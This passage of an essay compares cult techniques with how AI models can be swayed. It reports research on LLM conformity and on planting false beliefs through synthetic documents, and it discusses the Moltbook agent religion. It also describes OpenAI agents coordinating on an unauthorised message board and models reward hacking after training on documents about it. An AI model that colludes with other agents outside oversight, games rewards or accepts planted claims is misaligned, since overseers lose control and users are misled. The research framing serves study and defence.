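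The colour groups are the most revealing case because a group's colour has no bearing on whether its members are right. A model in Group Blue was still about four times as likely to adopt a mistake from Blue as from Green. Seeking accurate information would not explain this difference, but imitating human writing might. Human writing is full of people who side with their own group, and it includes accounts of psychology experiments with exactly this design.

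When Soffer and colleagues let the models reason before answering, conformity to unlabelled participants fell to 6.7 percent and most of the differences between groups disappeared. This suggests a shallow habit rather than loyalty, since a model that cared about its group would presumably still care after a few paragraphs of thought. But reasoning also makes models better at the tasks, so they may have conformed less because they were surer of the answer, just as a confident person may disagree with a group they love.

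Having an ally helped the models much less than it helped Asch's participants. When the mistaken majority came from the model's own group, a correct answer from another member of that group made no difference, and a correct answer from an outsider raised conformity to 21.4 percent. If this holds in real deployments, sending an outsider to correct a misled group of models could make them more likely to conform. The effect disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, so cheap systems that answer immediately are the most exposed to it.

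### How wrong a group can be

Asch's participants went along with the group even though they could see the right answer. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested how far leading models will follow a group away from what they would otherwise say. They gave six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, ten sentences with a missing word and recorded which words each model chose in 100 attempts. GPT-6 Luna, for example, most often called the destruction of a rainforest "relentless". The researchers then gave each model a choice of four words and showed it the answers of up to ten invented participants, who all preferred a word that the model seldom picked.

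With ten participants, the models chose the group's word 49 percentage points more often if they had already used it in at least 5 percent of their own attempts. The increase was 30 points for a new word with nearly the same meaning, 24 points for one with a partly similar meaning, and zero for one with a very different meaning. Going from five participants to ten added less than 3 points.

Weighing evidence would produce roughly this pattern, in which a system follows a group readily on close questions and never on absurd ones, even if it has no wish to please the group. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model puts the odds of a word being best at 1 to 3, and treats the group's agreement as evidence that multiplies those odds by 10. The odds become 10 to 3, and the model switches. If the odds start at 1 to 100,000, the same evidence raises them only to 1 to 10,000, and the group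 has no visible effect.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou assume, without testing it, that social pressure has no meaningful analogue in a language model. Their results are consistent with this view, because a strong wish to fit in should have led to at least some absurd answers, but they don't rule out a weaker wish. The prompts listed others' answers but included no threat like the performance review that influenced GPT-5.1.

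The same researchers suggest that an attacker could lead a model away from its own judgement in small, plausible steps, much as cults raise their demands gradually. Their data only partly support this. When the choice was between a word close to the model's favourite and one somewhat further away, the group moved the models by 43 points. When it was between the somewhat distant word and a very distant one, the group moved them by less than 1 point. An attacker following these steps would have failed at the last one, unless they found intermediate words to use.

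All four experiments measured behaviour, and both imitation and a real wish to belong can produce the same behaviour. A real wish should affect what a system does even where human writing offers no example to imitate, and it should make the system give up something it would otherwise obtain. None of the experiments looked for this. They do show that a language model needs no social drive to yield to a group, because treating other answers as evidence is enough. A controlled AGI could yield in the same way whenever it mistook repetition for independent testimony. A social-instinct AGI with approval reward would have a second reason to yield, because the group's disapproval would lower its reward.

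### Copies that agree without pressure

Cults work hard to make their members think alike, but agents that run on the same model start out thinking alike. An agent here is a language model that can use tools and act towards a goal with little supervision. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents began building a game at the same time, and 18 of them chose the same name for their part of the project. When Anthropic's researchers asked other agents to write short fiction on any subject, several called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

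The same recruitment rate can pose a greater risk among copies of one AI model than among people. If 1,000 people each have a 10 percent chance of joining a group and decide independently, about 100 will join, and there is practically no chance that all of them will. If 1,000 copies of one model face the same argument in the same situation, the average may also be 100, but there could be a one in ten chance that nearly all of them accept it and otherwise almost none do. Agents with different histories and instructions would vary more, but an argument that would be only a nuisance among people could still endanger a whole system if every copy might accept it at once.

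Agreement among copies of one model is also poor evidence that they are right. In the example with the lines, seven copies giving the same answer might be little better evidence than one, but an eighth agent could easily mistake them for seven independent sources.

A group of agents can ignore what one of its members knows even when it punishes nobody for doubting. Anthropic's researchers gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents shared favoured the wrong option, while the facts that pointed to the right one were scattered among individual agents. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Human groups make the same mistake when people never mention what only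 they know, or drop it once the others agree.

### Crustafarianism

In late January 2026 a website called Moltbook opened as a discussion forum for AI agents, with humans allowed only to watch. Within days an agent called RenBot had announced a religion called Crustafarianism. Its doctrine, which Hyde (2026) describes in *Prophet bots*, compares an agent to a lobster that sheds its shell. The shell is the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. When the window fills up or closes, the agent loses what it knew, and the religion teaches agents to discard what is stale and preserve what is true. It has five tenets, three rituals and 32 verses, including "One truth beats ten hot takes". According to its website, it has 1,061 adherents.

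The story spread as evidence that machines had founded a religion on their own. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) argues that humans were behind it. The software that runs these agents normally wakes them at fixed intervals of four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. Li measured regularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2. Gaps of 6 minutes, 12 minutes, 30 minutes and 15.2 hours have the same average but give about 1.6, which looks more like a person giving the agent several orders in one sitting and then stopping for the night.

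Among the 9,838 agents with enough posts to judge, 15.3 percent scored below 0.5 for irregularity, which Li classes as autonomous, and 54.8 percent scored above 1, which Li classes as human-influenced. The account that first announced the Church of Molt, on 29 January, was in the human-influenced group. The site then closed for 44 hours after a security failure, and operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Crustafarianism's share of posts fell from 0.51 percent before the closure to 0.18 percent afterwards. Li infers that the religion depended on human effort.

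The timing of the first post is reasonable but indirect evidence of human prompting. The fall in interest is weaker evidence, because the joke may have worn off. Use of the phrase "my human" fell even more steeply, though Li traces it to the site's own instructions to agents rather than to human prompting. Li also describes the reopening in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In one, human-run agents came back first because their owners noticed the closure. In the other, regular agents resumed before the human operators returned. Human prompting remains the most likely origin of Crustafarianism, but the method cannot prove it for any individual account.

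The comparison with cults depends more on whether agents converted one another than on who wrote the first post, and there is little sign of such conversion. About 91 percent of the posts and comments on Crustafarianism and five other sensational themes were new posts rather than replies. The number of adherents is also a poor measure of the number of independent decisions. Security researchers found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, so a dozen people could have controlled all of the church's adherents at that rate.

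*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) draws on a much larger Moltbook dataset, with 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 active agents up to October 2026. Weekly active agents peaked at about 124,000 during the launch and then fell by more than 90%. The site resembles a human forum in several respects. A few posts receive most of the comments, and a ten-hour-old post attracts new comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post.

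Agents differ from people in how they give approval. On Reddit, the human forum that Moltbook copies, upvotes grow in proportion to the number of comments. On Moltbook they grow more slowly:

upvotes ∝ comments^0.79

A discussion with ten times as many comments gets only about six times as many upvotes. De Marzo and colleagues ruled out several explanations, such as the standing of the post's author, but do not know the cause.

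Reply chains on Moltbook are also short. In discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain typically had three steps. Li found that when one agent commented on another's post, the second agent commented on a post by the first in about 1 percent of cases, compared with 20 to 30 percent in human networks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that the site is mostly "a thin simulacrum of human online behavior". Cult recruiters rely on repeated, personal contact with the same few people, which Moltbook's agents hardly ever have. The site is therefore a poor test of whether agents could capture one another under more favourable conditions.

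There is also a case that AI systems could never develop anything like human religion. According to the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, religion began with physical activities such as singing, dancing and eating together, which release endorphins, the brain's own painkillers, and strengthen the bonds within a group. Doctrine came much later, when people moved into large settlements and needed a reason to trust strangers. If Dunbar is right, an AI system lacks the body, the needs and the history from which religion grew. It could produce scripture, but it would only be imitating doctrine, the most recent part of religion.

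This is a good reason to doubt that any agent on Moltbook was devout. It is a weaker reason to doubt that doctrine influenced them, because a language model acts on text, and a doctrine might change its behaviour without rituals such as dancing. Doctrine may even serve one of the functions Dunbar describes, because agents that have never met also need some reason to cooperate.

### Why agents join a shared effort

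A more serious case of cooperation among strangers came in July 2026. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined one shared effort. In their written reasoning, they gave mostly practical reasons, such as obtaining information or resources for their own tasks, though Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* quotes one agent that carried on partly because it saw "peers doing it".

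The simplest explanation for why agents join a group is that the group is useful to them. An agent with a very hard task has good reason to join others who may have found something helpful, even without any loyalty to them. This also explains some behaviour that looks selfless. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the rest, but at least one reasoned that its chance was already close to zero, so it had little to lose. Usefulness explains less well why some agents kept helping after finishing their own tasks.

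Training might explain that. OpenAI says it trains agents to communicate while they work on the same task, and it believes that agents without communication tools began to collaborate because they had generalised from that training. *reward sacrifice in the hugging face incident may generalize*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, goes further and proposes that each agent's reward during training was its group's total score. Suppose five agents each have a 10 percent chance of solving a task, and one can raise the others' chances to 30 percent by giving up its own. Its own expected score falls by 0.1, but the group's rises by 4 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. Training on the group's score would therefore reinforce the sacrifice, and the habit might persist where agents shared no reward.

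OpenAI has not confirmed that it used such a reward. One reader of the essay suggests instead that the agents had learned to follow whatever instructions they found around them, as ants follow trails left by other ants. Agents that had learned to value the group's score should make sacrifices when they judge that the group will benefit, while agents that had learned to follow instructions should make sacrifices when another agent tells them to. The reader found examples of both in the investigators' report. A habit of following instructions would be more useful to a cult leader, because it works whether or not anybody benefits.

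Shared identity is a third explanation. Some of the agents called the group a "swarm" or a "collective", and researchers have found that models' ideas of what they are can change during a conversation. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests that this identity could have spread through the message board. An agent that read messages addressed to a swarm might begin to think of itself as a member, write in the same style and influence the next reader. But people also say "we" about companies they work for only because of the pay, and a reader of that essay thinks the agents were simply trading favours. The claim that shared identity led agents to put the group first would need evidence from the messages that they began to use such language before their behaviour changed.

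Agents' explanations cannot establish why they join a group. When Hu and Qu asked models to justify their changed answers, the models usually gave reasons related to the question and seldom mentioned the inserted lines that had swayed them. A better test would vary one condition at a time. If agents join for gain, they should leave when the group has nothing to offer them. If they join out of identity, they should be easier to recruit when the messages say "we" than when they make the same offer without it. If training is the cause, models from developers who do not reward teamwork should be less willing to join.

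A reward function could also make brain-like AGI willing to make sacrifices for a group. To get more work done, a company that runs many copies of a controlled AGI might reward each copy for the whole team's success. The copies would still not want one another's approval, but each would have a reason to make sacrifices for the others. Anyone who could convince a copy that a sacrifice would help the team could exploit this.

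## Control of information

A group can mislead people without lying, by choosing which truths they hear. This does not require affection, fear or exhaustion, and it can work regardless of what the learner wants.

### Ten trials and four reports

Suppose a group's doctrine includes a herbal remedy for migraine. If the doctrine is true, the remedy succeeds 70 percent of the time. If it is false, patients get better anyway 40 percent of the time. A newcomer who hears of a success can work out how far to change their mind with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. In its odds form the rule is

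new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the doctrine is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Odds of 1 mean the doctrine is as likely to be true as false, and odds of 9 mean it has a 90% chance of being true. Each success multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, and each failure multiplies them by 0.3/0.6, or 0.5.

The group tries the remedy ten times and it succeeds four times, which is the average for a worthless remedy. The group tells the newcomer only about the four successes. A naive learner who starts at even odds multiplies them by 1.75 for each success, which raises them to about 9.4, or about 90 percent belief in the doctrine. A learner who knows that there were ten trials also halves the odds for each of the six failures, which brings them down to about 0.15, or 13 percent belief.

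The naive learner's mistake was to treat the reports as if nobody had selected them, though every report was true and the arithmetic was correct. The same four successes can justify very different beliefs, depending on how the group chose what to report.

| What the group did | Odds multiplied by | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Held four trials and reported them all | 9.4 | 90% |
| Kept going until it had four successes, and hid the failures | 1 | 50% |
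| Held ten trials and reported only the successes | 0.15 | 13% |

The reports in the middle row provide no evidence about the remedy, because the group would eventually have had four successes to announce whether or not it worked. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Read the Sequences), an essay on reasoning, describes a similar case. Somebody flips a biased coin ten times and announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The chance that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything, depending on the speaker's rule for choosing which flips to mention.

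Suspicion alone only partly corrects for hidden failures. A learner who thinks it equally likely that the group held four trials and reported them all, or held ten and hid the failures, should end up at almost exactly 50 percent. That removes the false confidence, but to get down to 13 percent the learner has to find out how many trials there were. The group's reports will not reveal this, but a former member who watched the failures could, as could a pharmacist who sold the group ten doses. Correcting for a filter therefore requires an accurate model of it, and building that model takes information from outside the filter.

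A rival group that wanted to discredit the remedy and reported only the six failures would help nearly as much, because the newcomer would then have all ten results without having to trust either side. Courts rely on the same idea when they let two opposed parties present evidence. But the essay warns against using knowledge of filters as an excuse to dismiss every unwelcome argument, a habit that cults encourage towards outsiders.

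### Crippled epistemology

The political scientist Russell Hardin argued that people can hold extreme beliefs without reasoning badly. His phrase "crippled epistemology" comes from *The Crippled Epistemology of Extremism* (2002), where epistemology means how a person comes to know things. According to a summary of his argument in *Politics' 'crippled epistemology'* (Bend Bulletin, 2012), many extremists get their information from a few sources that all support what they already believe, and are not stupid, insane or badly educated. In *How Do You Know?*, Hardin (2009) applies the idea to everyone, arguing that an action that looks irrational to an observer may make good sense given what the person knows.

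Sunstein and Vermeule (2009), in *Conspiracy Theories*, use Hardin's idea to explain why people accept false stories about secret plots. They distinguish whether a belief is true from whether the believer has good reason to hold it. Children who believe in Santa Claus are wrong, but they have good reason to believe, because what their parents tell them is usually true. Similarly, a member of an isolated group may be justified in holding a belief that the information available in the wider society would not support.

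Baurmann (2007), in *Rational Fundamentalism?*, explains why it is hard for members to check what they are told. Almost everything anyone knows comes from other people. Someone who cannot follow aerodynamics can still see that aeroplanes fly, and takes this as a sign that engineers are competent. But no individual sees enough such successes to judge science as a whole, so they depend on friends, journalists and strangers for the rest. They also learn whom to trust mostly from others. In the end they rely on people they know personally, and how well this works depends on how varied those people are.

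If a group's members distrust everyone outside it, any checks they make on their beliefs rely on the group itself. Baurmann calls the result a "fundamentalist equilibrium", in which isolation, trust within the group and strange beliefs sustain one another. He applies the model to ordinary members, not leaders, and does not claim it explains every case.

Nguyen's *Hostile Epistemology* describes a competing approach, "vice epistemology", which puts more of the blame on bad intellectual character. Hassan's story gives some support to both approaches. He had spent 19 years outside the Unification Church and lived in New York, where critics of Moon were not hard to find, so a shortage of sources cannot fully explain why he believed within two weeks. It explains much better why he kept believing for as long as he saw only other members. He might not even have noticed the shortage. The psychologist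 David Dunning argues that people often cannot tell when they lack expertise, and much the same is true of missing evidence. A newcomer who hears of the four successes but not the six failures does not notice that anything is missing.

If bad character were the main cause, a machine free of laziness and wishful thinking would be fairly safe. But if Hardin is right, better reasoning gives a machine little protection, because the naive learner in the migraine example had already reasoned correctly from the information it had.

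### What a developer controls

A developer chooses a language model's training text from the start, whereas a cult recruits people whom others have already educated. In practice this control is coarse, because there is far more text than anyone could check and much of it contains opposing views. But a developer can leave out a subject or add its own documents. For instance, Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on artificial documents that agree with the company's written principles for them.

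Such documents can change how a model acts as well as what it can recite. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, which they call preliminary, trained models on texts that discussed Claude's supposed tendency to cheat on its tasks but gave no examples of it. The models cheated more or less often depending on what the texts claimed. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models could learn different values from the same later training if they had first been trained on documents about different sets of principles. A cult can raise people on descriptions of the members they will become only if they are born into it.

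Memory is also easier to control in a machine. A group can press members to distrust their own recollections, but whoever runs an AI system can delete or rewrite its stored notes. They can also control what the system learns about the present by filtering its search results. A recruit knows when their telephone has been taken away, but a model whose search tool returns only approved pages receives an ordinary list of results, with nothing to show what is missing.

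Most developers have less reason to deceive their models than a cult leader has to deceive followers, since customers notice when a model gets things wrong. Developers also have reason to let independent testers compare the model's beliefs with the facts. But someone with other motives could still use the developer's control of information after breaking in or buying the company.

### Forty thousand documents about a cake

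Researchers have deliberately planted false beliefs in language models, usually for safety purposes. A model that wrongly believes nobody is watching may reveal how it behaves unobserved, and a plausible falsehood can replace dangerous knowledge. These experiments also come close to directly testing what control of information can do to a model.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used a technique called synthetic document finetuning to plant 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. For each fact, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. Another model turned this into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama to predict the text, much as it was originally trained. Producing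 the documents for one fact cost about $80, or $16 with a cheaper model.

They compared this with prompting the model using the most persuasive instructions they could write, and with editing the parts of the network that seem to store a fact. Editing worked poorly throughout.

Slocum and colleagues counted a planted fact as a deep belief only if it influenced related tasks, survived challenge, and resembled genuine knowledge in the model's internal activity. One planted fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Without mentioning this fact, the researchers asked for code to run a smart oven, safety advice for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast the ovens wear out. Models trained on the documents generally used the planted fact anyway, as did models that had it in their prompt. Models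 trained only on English documents gave the false answers just as readily in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

Variety in the documents was important for this. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about as well but applied the fact much less to indirect ones. A group that works its doctrine into lectures, songs, diets and news commentary may have the same advantage over one that only has its members recite a creed.

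However, a doctrine is more than one fact about cakes, and Slocum and colleagues note that they did not test connected systems of belief or beliefs about what is right. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, comes somewhat closer by examining models trained on politically liberal or conservative conversations. The shift in opinion weakened as questions moved further from the training topics, but it still affected a separate task that measured gender bias.

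### Which beliefs survived a challenge

The prompted models had seemed as convinced of the planted fact as the trained ones until Slocum and colleagues challenged them. The researchers told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the error in a text that repeated the fact, and had another model spend four turns pointing out contradictions. The prompted models often gave up the fact. The trained models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model that it was true.

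In August 2022, voters in Kansas rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state's constitution. A model trained on documents reporting the opposite result maintained that the amendment had passed by 52 percent to 48. When its opponent asked how a vote that close could have had such immediate effects, it cited high turnout in rural counties and a ban that had been waiting in the courts. Both details came from the invented documents.

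More time to reason made little difference. Slocum and colleagues planted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It changed its position partway through at most 10 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that training in reasoning seldom rewards a model for questioning what it is sure of. Larger models held the false beliefs at least as firmly as smaller ones. This fits Hardin's view better than the idea that poor reasoning explains such beliefs.

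The planted beliefs that failed were those that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, rather than the square, used the false law to solve physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text. Slocum and colleagues also searched the internal activity of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, for signs that would distinguish planted falsehoods from truths.

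| Kind of planted fact | Example | Could the test tell it from true facts? |
|---|---|---|
| An event after the training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| An earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | For two facts out of five |
| A subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually |
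| A gross error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Usually |

A detectable difference does not prove disbelief. The test may have picked up on the wording of the planted documents, which used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that measurement is the main problem in this research because language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs. The gravity example supports this view, since the question of whether the model "really" believed the inverse cube law may have no answer beyond a list of the situations in which it used the law.

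### Knowing about the filter and using that knowledge

Hassan doubted Singer's view that people who know what is happening are safe from thought reform, and for language models the evidence supports his doubt. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about synthetic document finetuning, then used that technique to plant facts in it. The model came to believe them as strongly as a model without that training.

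The researchers also disclosed the filter plainly, with a warning at the top of every document that it was synthetic and had been inserted to make language models believe something false. Some versions listed the false claims. When asked, the models recognised from the warning that the documents were untrustworthy. Yet after training on them, the models believed the more plausible false claims about as much as they had without the warning. Only their belief in the gross errors weakened.

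One explanation is that this kind of training adjusts a model to predict the text better, and nothing in the process makes it act on the warning. Unlike the naive learner in the migraine example, who did not know about the missing trials, these models could have described the problem and still learned without correcting for it.

Slocum and colleagues found one change that did prevent belief. They trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a false account was true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers. They suggest that it had learned to play a part and had stored the falsehood as belonging to that part. If so, a learner is safer when it can record a claim as something a character would say rather than as a fact. A recruit who only pretended to believe the lectures might be protected in the same way, although the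 essays about Putin suggest that playing a part has its own risks.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to plant beliefs with much less work. They trained a single small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of falsehoods, instead of training a separate model for each one. Each document came after a prompt that briefly stated its fact inside a special tag. They hoped the model would then believe any new fact placed in the tag.

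A trial counted as a success only if the model acted on the fact and never cited the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts it had not seen in training, the original model succeeded 9 percent of the time. After training on 100 facts the rate was 65 percent, and after 10,000 it was 86 percent. The model abandoned these beliefs more easily under repeated challenge than beliefs planted by separate training. The method also worked less well for facts about events after the model's training data ended, though these had been the easiest to plant in the earlier work. The model knew nothing about those events, so it tended to cite the prompt as its source.

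Further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag raised the success rate, but Sutradhar and Roger point out that this weakens the measure, since a model can learn to hide its source without believing what it was told. They therefore searched the model's internal activity for words such as "false" and "wrong", which appeared often when the original model dealt with a false fact and much less often in the trained one. If the method works on larger models, control over a few lines of the prompt could do what now takes thousands of documents.

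### Whether a well-read system can be enclosed

A language model trained on a large part of the internet already contains much that contradicts any particular doctrine, so it may seem impossible to control its information. Slocum and colleagues' results partly support this. False facts took hold better when the unmodified model assigned them a higher probability, and this alone accounted for nearly 60 percent of the variation on most of their measures.

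Prior knowledge of a subject can delay a naive learner's conversion but not prevent it. Suppose a well-read learner gives the migraine doctrine odds of only 1 to 10,000. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the four reported successes are still worse than 1 to 1,000. But if the learner keeps taking reports at face value, 17 successes are enough to pass even odds, because 1.75¹⁷ is about 13,500. At a success rate of 40 percent, the group needs about 43 trials to collect that many. Knowing that the group filters its reports would prevent the conversion.

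In the experiments, planted beliefs typically appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, a tiny amount compared with the model's earlier training data. Grossly false beliefs took hold better with more. The models retained what they had learned earlier, so they were not cut off from other information in the ordinary sense, but their earlier training contained too little on the point in question to outweigh the new documents.

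A manipulator can also choose claims that the model has little information to check. Its training data does not cover last week's events, a company's private correspondence, or whether an auditor approved a change this morning. Claims about such things are plausible and hard to contradict, like the most successful facts in the experiments, and they may be all a manipulator needs. A model can be led to hand over a password without adopting anything like a cult's religious beliefs, if it believes that the person asking has permission.

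Web access might fill such gaps, but it can also widen them. When Slocum and colleagues simulated a web search that returned a detailed true account, the planted beliefs became much weaker. When the search returned the false account, a model without planted beliefs moved about as far towards the falsehood. Of the ways they tried to present evidence during a conversation, a search result had the strongest effect and a system prompt the weakest. They advise anyone who deploys a model with planted beliefs to keep detailed evidence against those beliefs out of its context, which fits Lifton's description of milieu control.

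### A learner that starts with nothing

The objection is weaker still for a brain-like AGI, at least early on. If Byrnes is right that the cortex learns from scratch, such a system would begin with no knowledge that could contradict its teachers. Its developers could choose everything it reads for as long as they liked. It would resemble a child born into a group more than a student recruited at 19. Early falsehoods could also make later ones easier to accept, because a learner judges new claims by what it already believes.

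Restricting or falsifying an AGI's information on every subject would make it less useful. An AGI designing solar cells needs accurate physics and chemistry, and anyone who falsified those would get bad solar cells. Controlling only what it learns about its owners would do much less harm to its work. A cult can have excellent chemists among its members, and an AGI could likewise know everything about silicon but only what its owners wanted it to know about them.

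The AGI would also learn from its own actions, which are harder to filter than reports. If a cell design fails on the bench, the AGI learns something from the failure, whatever its teachers have told it. If the learner who reached 90 percent confidence in the migraine remedy now runs ten trials and four succeed, its odds fall from 9.4 to about 1.4, a belief of 58 percent. It is still too confident, because it continues to count the group's four successes at face value. Direct experience also helps only with claims that have visible consequences. When a laboratory assistant runs the experiment and types in the result, the AGI doesn't have direct experience and must again trust a report.

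The AGI's curiosity drive might lead it to ask how many trials there had been. It might also be better than today's language models at learning that a document contains a claim without coming to believe it. People usually do this when they read novels, and a system that learned as people do might too, but nobody has built one to test.

Developers will sometimes have good reasons to withhold information, such as instructions for making weapons, from an AGI. They can do so without misleading it about everything else if they tell it truthfully that something is missing, roughly how much, and why. In the migraine example, a learner who knows that the group ran ten trials and announces every success can work out that six failed without reading a report of any failure.

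## Doctrines that absorb contrary evidence

No group can keep out every unwelcome fact. A member's brother calls, a newspaper prints the leader's tax records, or the date of a prophecy passes and nothing happens. What members conclude from such events depends on what their doctrine led them to expect, and a group can word its doctrine so that almost nothing counts against it.

In *Here be Dragons*, Boudry (2011) describes several ways a belief system can absorb contrary evidence, drawing on work with fellow philosopher Johan Braeckman. In their terms, an "immunizing strategy" is an argument that defenders bring in from outside the belief system to protect it from criticism. An "epistemic defense mechanism" has the same effect but is part of the belief system itself. Vague wording in horoscopes is a strategy, because nothing in astrology requires it. The theory that a secret society controls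 the newspapers contains a defense mechanism, because it already explains why no newspaper reports on the society.

Boudry concedes that strategies for defending a doctrine are often hard to distinguish from defences built into it. The distinction could still matter for an AI system, because a built-in defence appears in every copy of the text, including any in a model's training data, while a strategy needs a defender present to answer objections.

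### Predictions that cannot fail

Astrologers favour predictions that allow both specific and very broad readings. Suppose a horoscope has 20 possible readings, and each has a 5 percent chance of coming true by luck in any month. The chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Someone who notices only the reading that came true will think a 1-in-20 coincidence has occurred and may multiply the odds in favour of astrology by 20. The correct factor is at most 1/0.64, or about 1.6. In a month when nothing fits, the same person can decide that the horoscope's true meaning has yet to emerge, as interpreters of Nostradamus do, so failures never lower their odds in favour of astrology.

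*The Truth of Messages from Beyond* (2026), an article about ancient oracles, argues that events can disprove only a particular interpretation of a prophecy, never the prophecy itself. This logic may be right, but if no outcome could have counted against a prophecy, its fulfilment is no evidence for it either.

Other groups make a bold prediction and weaken it afterwards. When Christ did not visibly return in 1873–74, the movement now known as Jehovah's Witnesses concluded that he had returned as an invisible spirit. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel compares this kind of retreat to that of a medieval castle's owners, who used the pleasant open land (the bailey) until they were attacked and then withdrew to a stone tower (the motte). A leader might promise recruits that meditation cures cancer, tell a doctor who objects that it only helps patients feel calmer, and return to promising cures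 when the doctor has gone. Recruits who hear both versions may mistake the good evidence that meditation calms patients for evidence that it cures them.

People can also decide which attempts to count after seeing the results. Boudry repeats a story from James Randi, a magician who tested psychic claims, about a water diviner who left his failures out of his score because, he said, his powers had obviously not been working on those occasions. Many believers in magic use results in the same way to judge whether somebody performed a ritual properly. They consider the ritual genuine if the patient recovers and assume something went wrong with it if not, so every ritual they count as genuine succeeds.

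All of these methods depend on deciding after the event what a prediction meant, so a learner that writes down in advance what would count as a failure is much harder to fool.

### What an excuse costs

Some excuses for a theory's failed predictions turn out to be true. In 1845, astronomers knew that Uranus did not move as Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the theory and blamed an unknown planet, and a year later astronomers found Neptune. Le Verrier then explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit with another unknown planet, Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it does not exist, and Einstein's theory of general relativity later explained the orbit.

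The psychologist Samuel Gershman uses these cases to ask how a rational person should divide the blame when a prediction fails. A failed prediction shows only that something in a set of assumptions is wrong. If a leader announces a flood for a certain date, members need to assume both that the leader hears from God and that a genuine prophet would get the date right. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, gives a formula for the simple case in which the failure rules out only the combination of the two:

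P(h | d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h))

Here h is the core belief that the leader hears from God, a is the further assumption about the date, and d is the failure. P(h) is the probability the member gave the core belief beforehand, and P(a | h) is the probability they gave the further assumption if the core belief was true. The formula gives the following results.

| How sure members were that a true prophet would get the date right | Belief in the leader falls from 50% to | Belief in the leader falls from 90% to | Belief in the leader falls from 99% to |
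|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 82% | 98% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% | 91% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% | 50% |

A devoted member can hear about a failed prophecy, blame the date and remain devoted without any error of reasoning. Gershman's main point is that stubborn beliefs do not have to come from wishful thinking. But unless the member was already certain, each failure makes the core belief somewhat less probable, and the losses add up. If a member starts at 90 percent and gives a true prophet an even chance of getting each date right, every failed date halves the odds. Four failures lower the odds from 9 to 1 to about 0.56 to 1, or a probability of 36 percent. A member who is still 90 percent sure after four failures has accepted the excuses without lowering their confidence as they should have.

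Adding details to an excuse makes it less probable. Suppose the leader explains that the message was genuine, that enemies garbled the date, and that God allowed this to test the group. The whole story cannot be more probable than its least probable part. If a member is 90 percent sure of the leader and assigns each of three added details a 50 percent chance given the rest, the story's probability is only 0.9 × 0.5³, or about 11 percent. It may sound more probable because it fits what happened so well. Gershman calls explanations "ad hoc" when they predict the known facts very well but were improbable beforehand.

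The proposal that Neptune existed was also ad hoc in this sense, but Le Verrier and Adams had made a new prediction that anybody with a good telescope could check. Excuses that blame invisible enemies seldom lead to predictions that anyone can check. The philosopher Imre Lakatos held that additions to a theory are a bad sign when they only protect it and lead to no new discoveries, and Boudry largely agrees.

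People may accept excuses easily because they expect causes to work reliably. Gershman describes an experiment in which four-year-olds saw a cause produce its effect only some of the time and inferred that something hidden was blocking it. A cult member whose prayers seem to work one day in three may likewise look for an obstacle and never consider luck. An artificial learner that assumed causes were reliable would have the same weakness, though its makers could teach it to treat chance as a serious explanation.

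### Discrediting critics in advance

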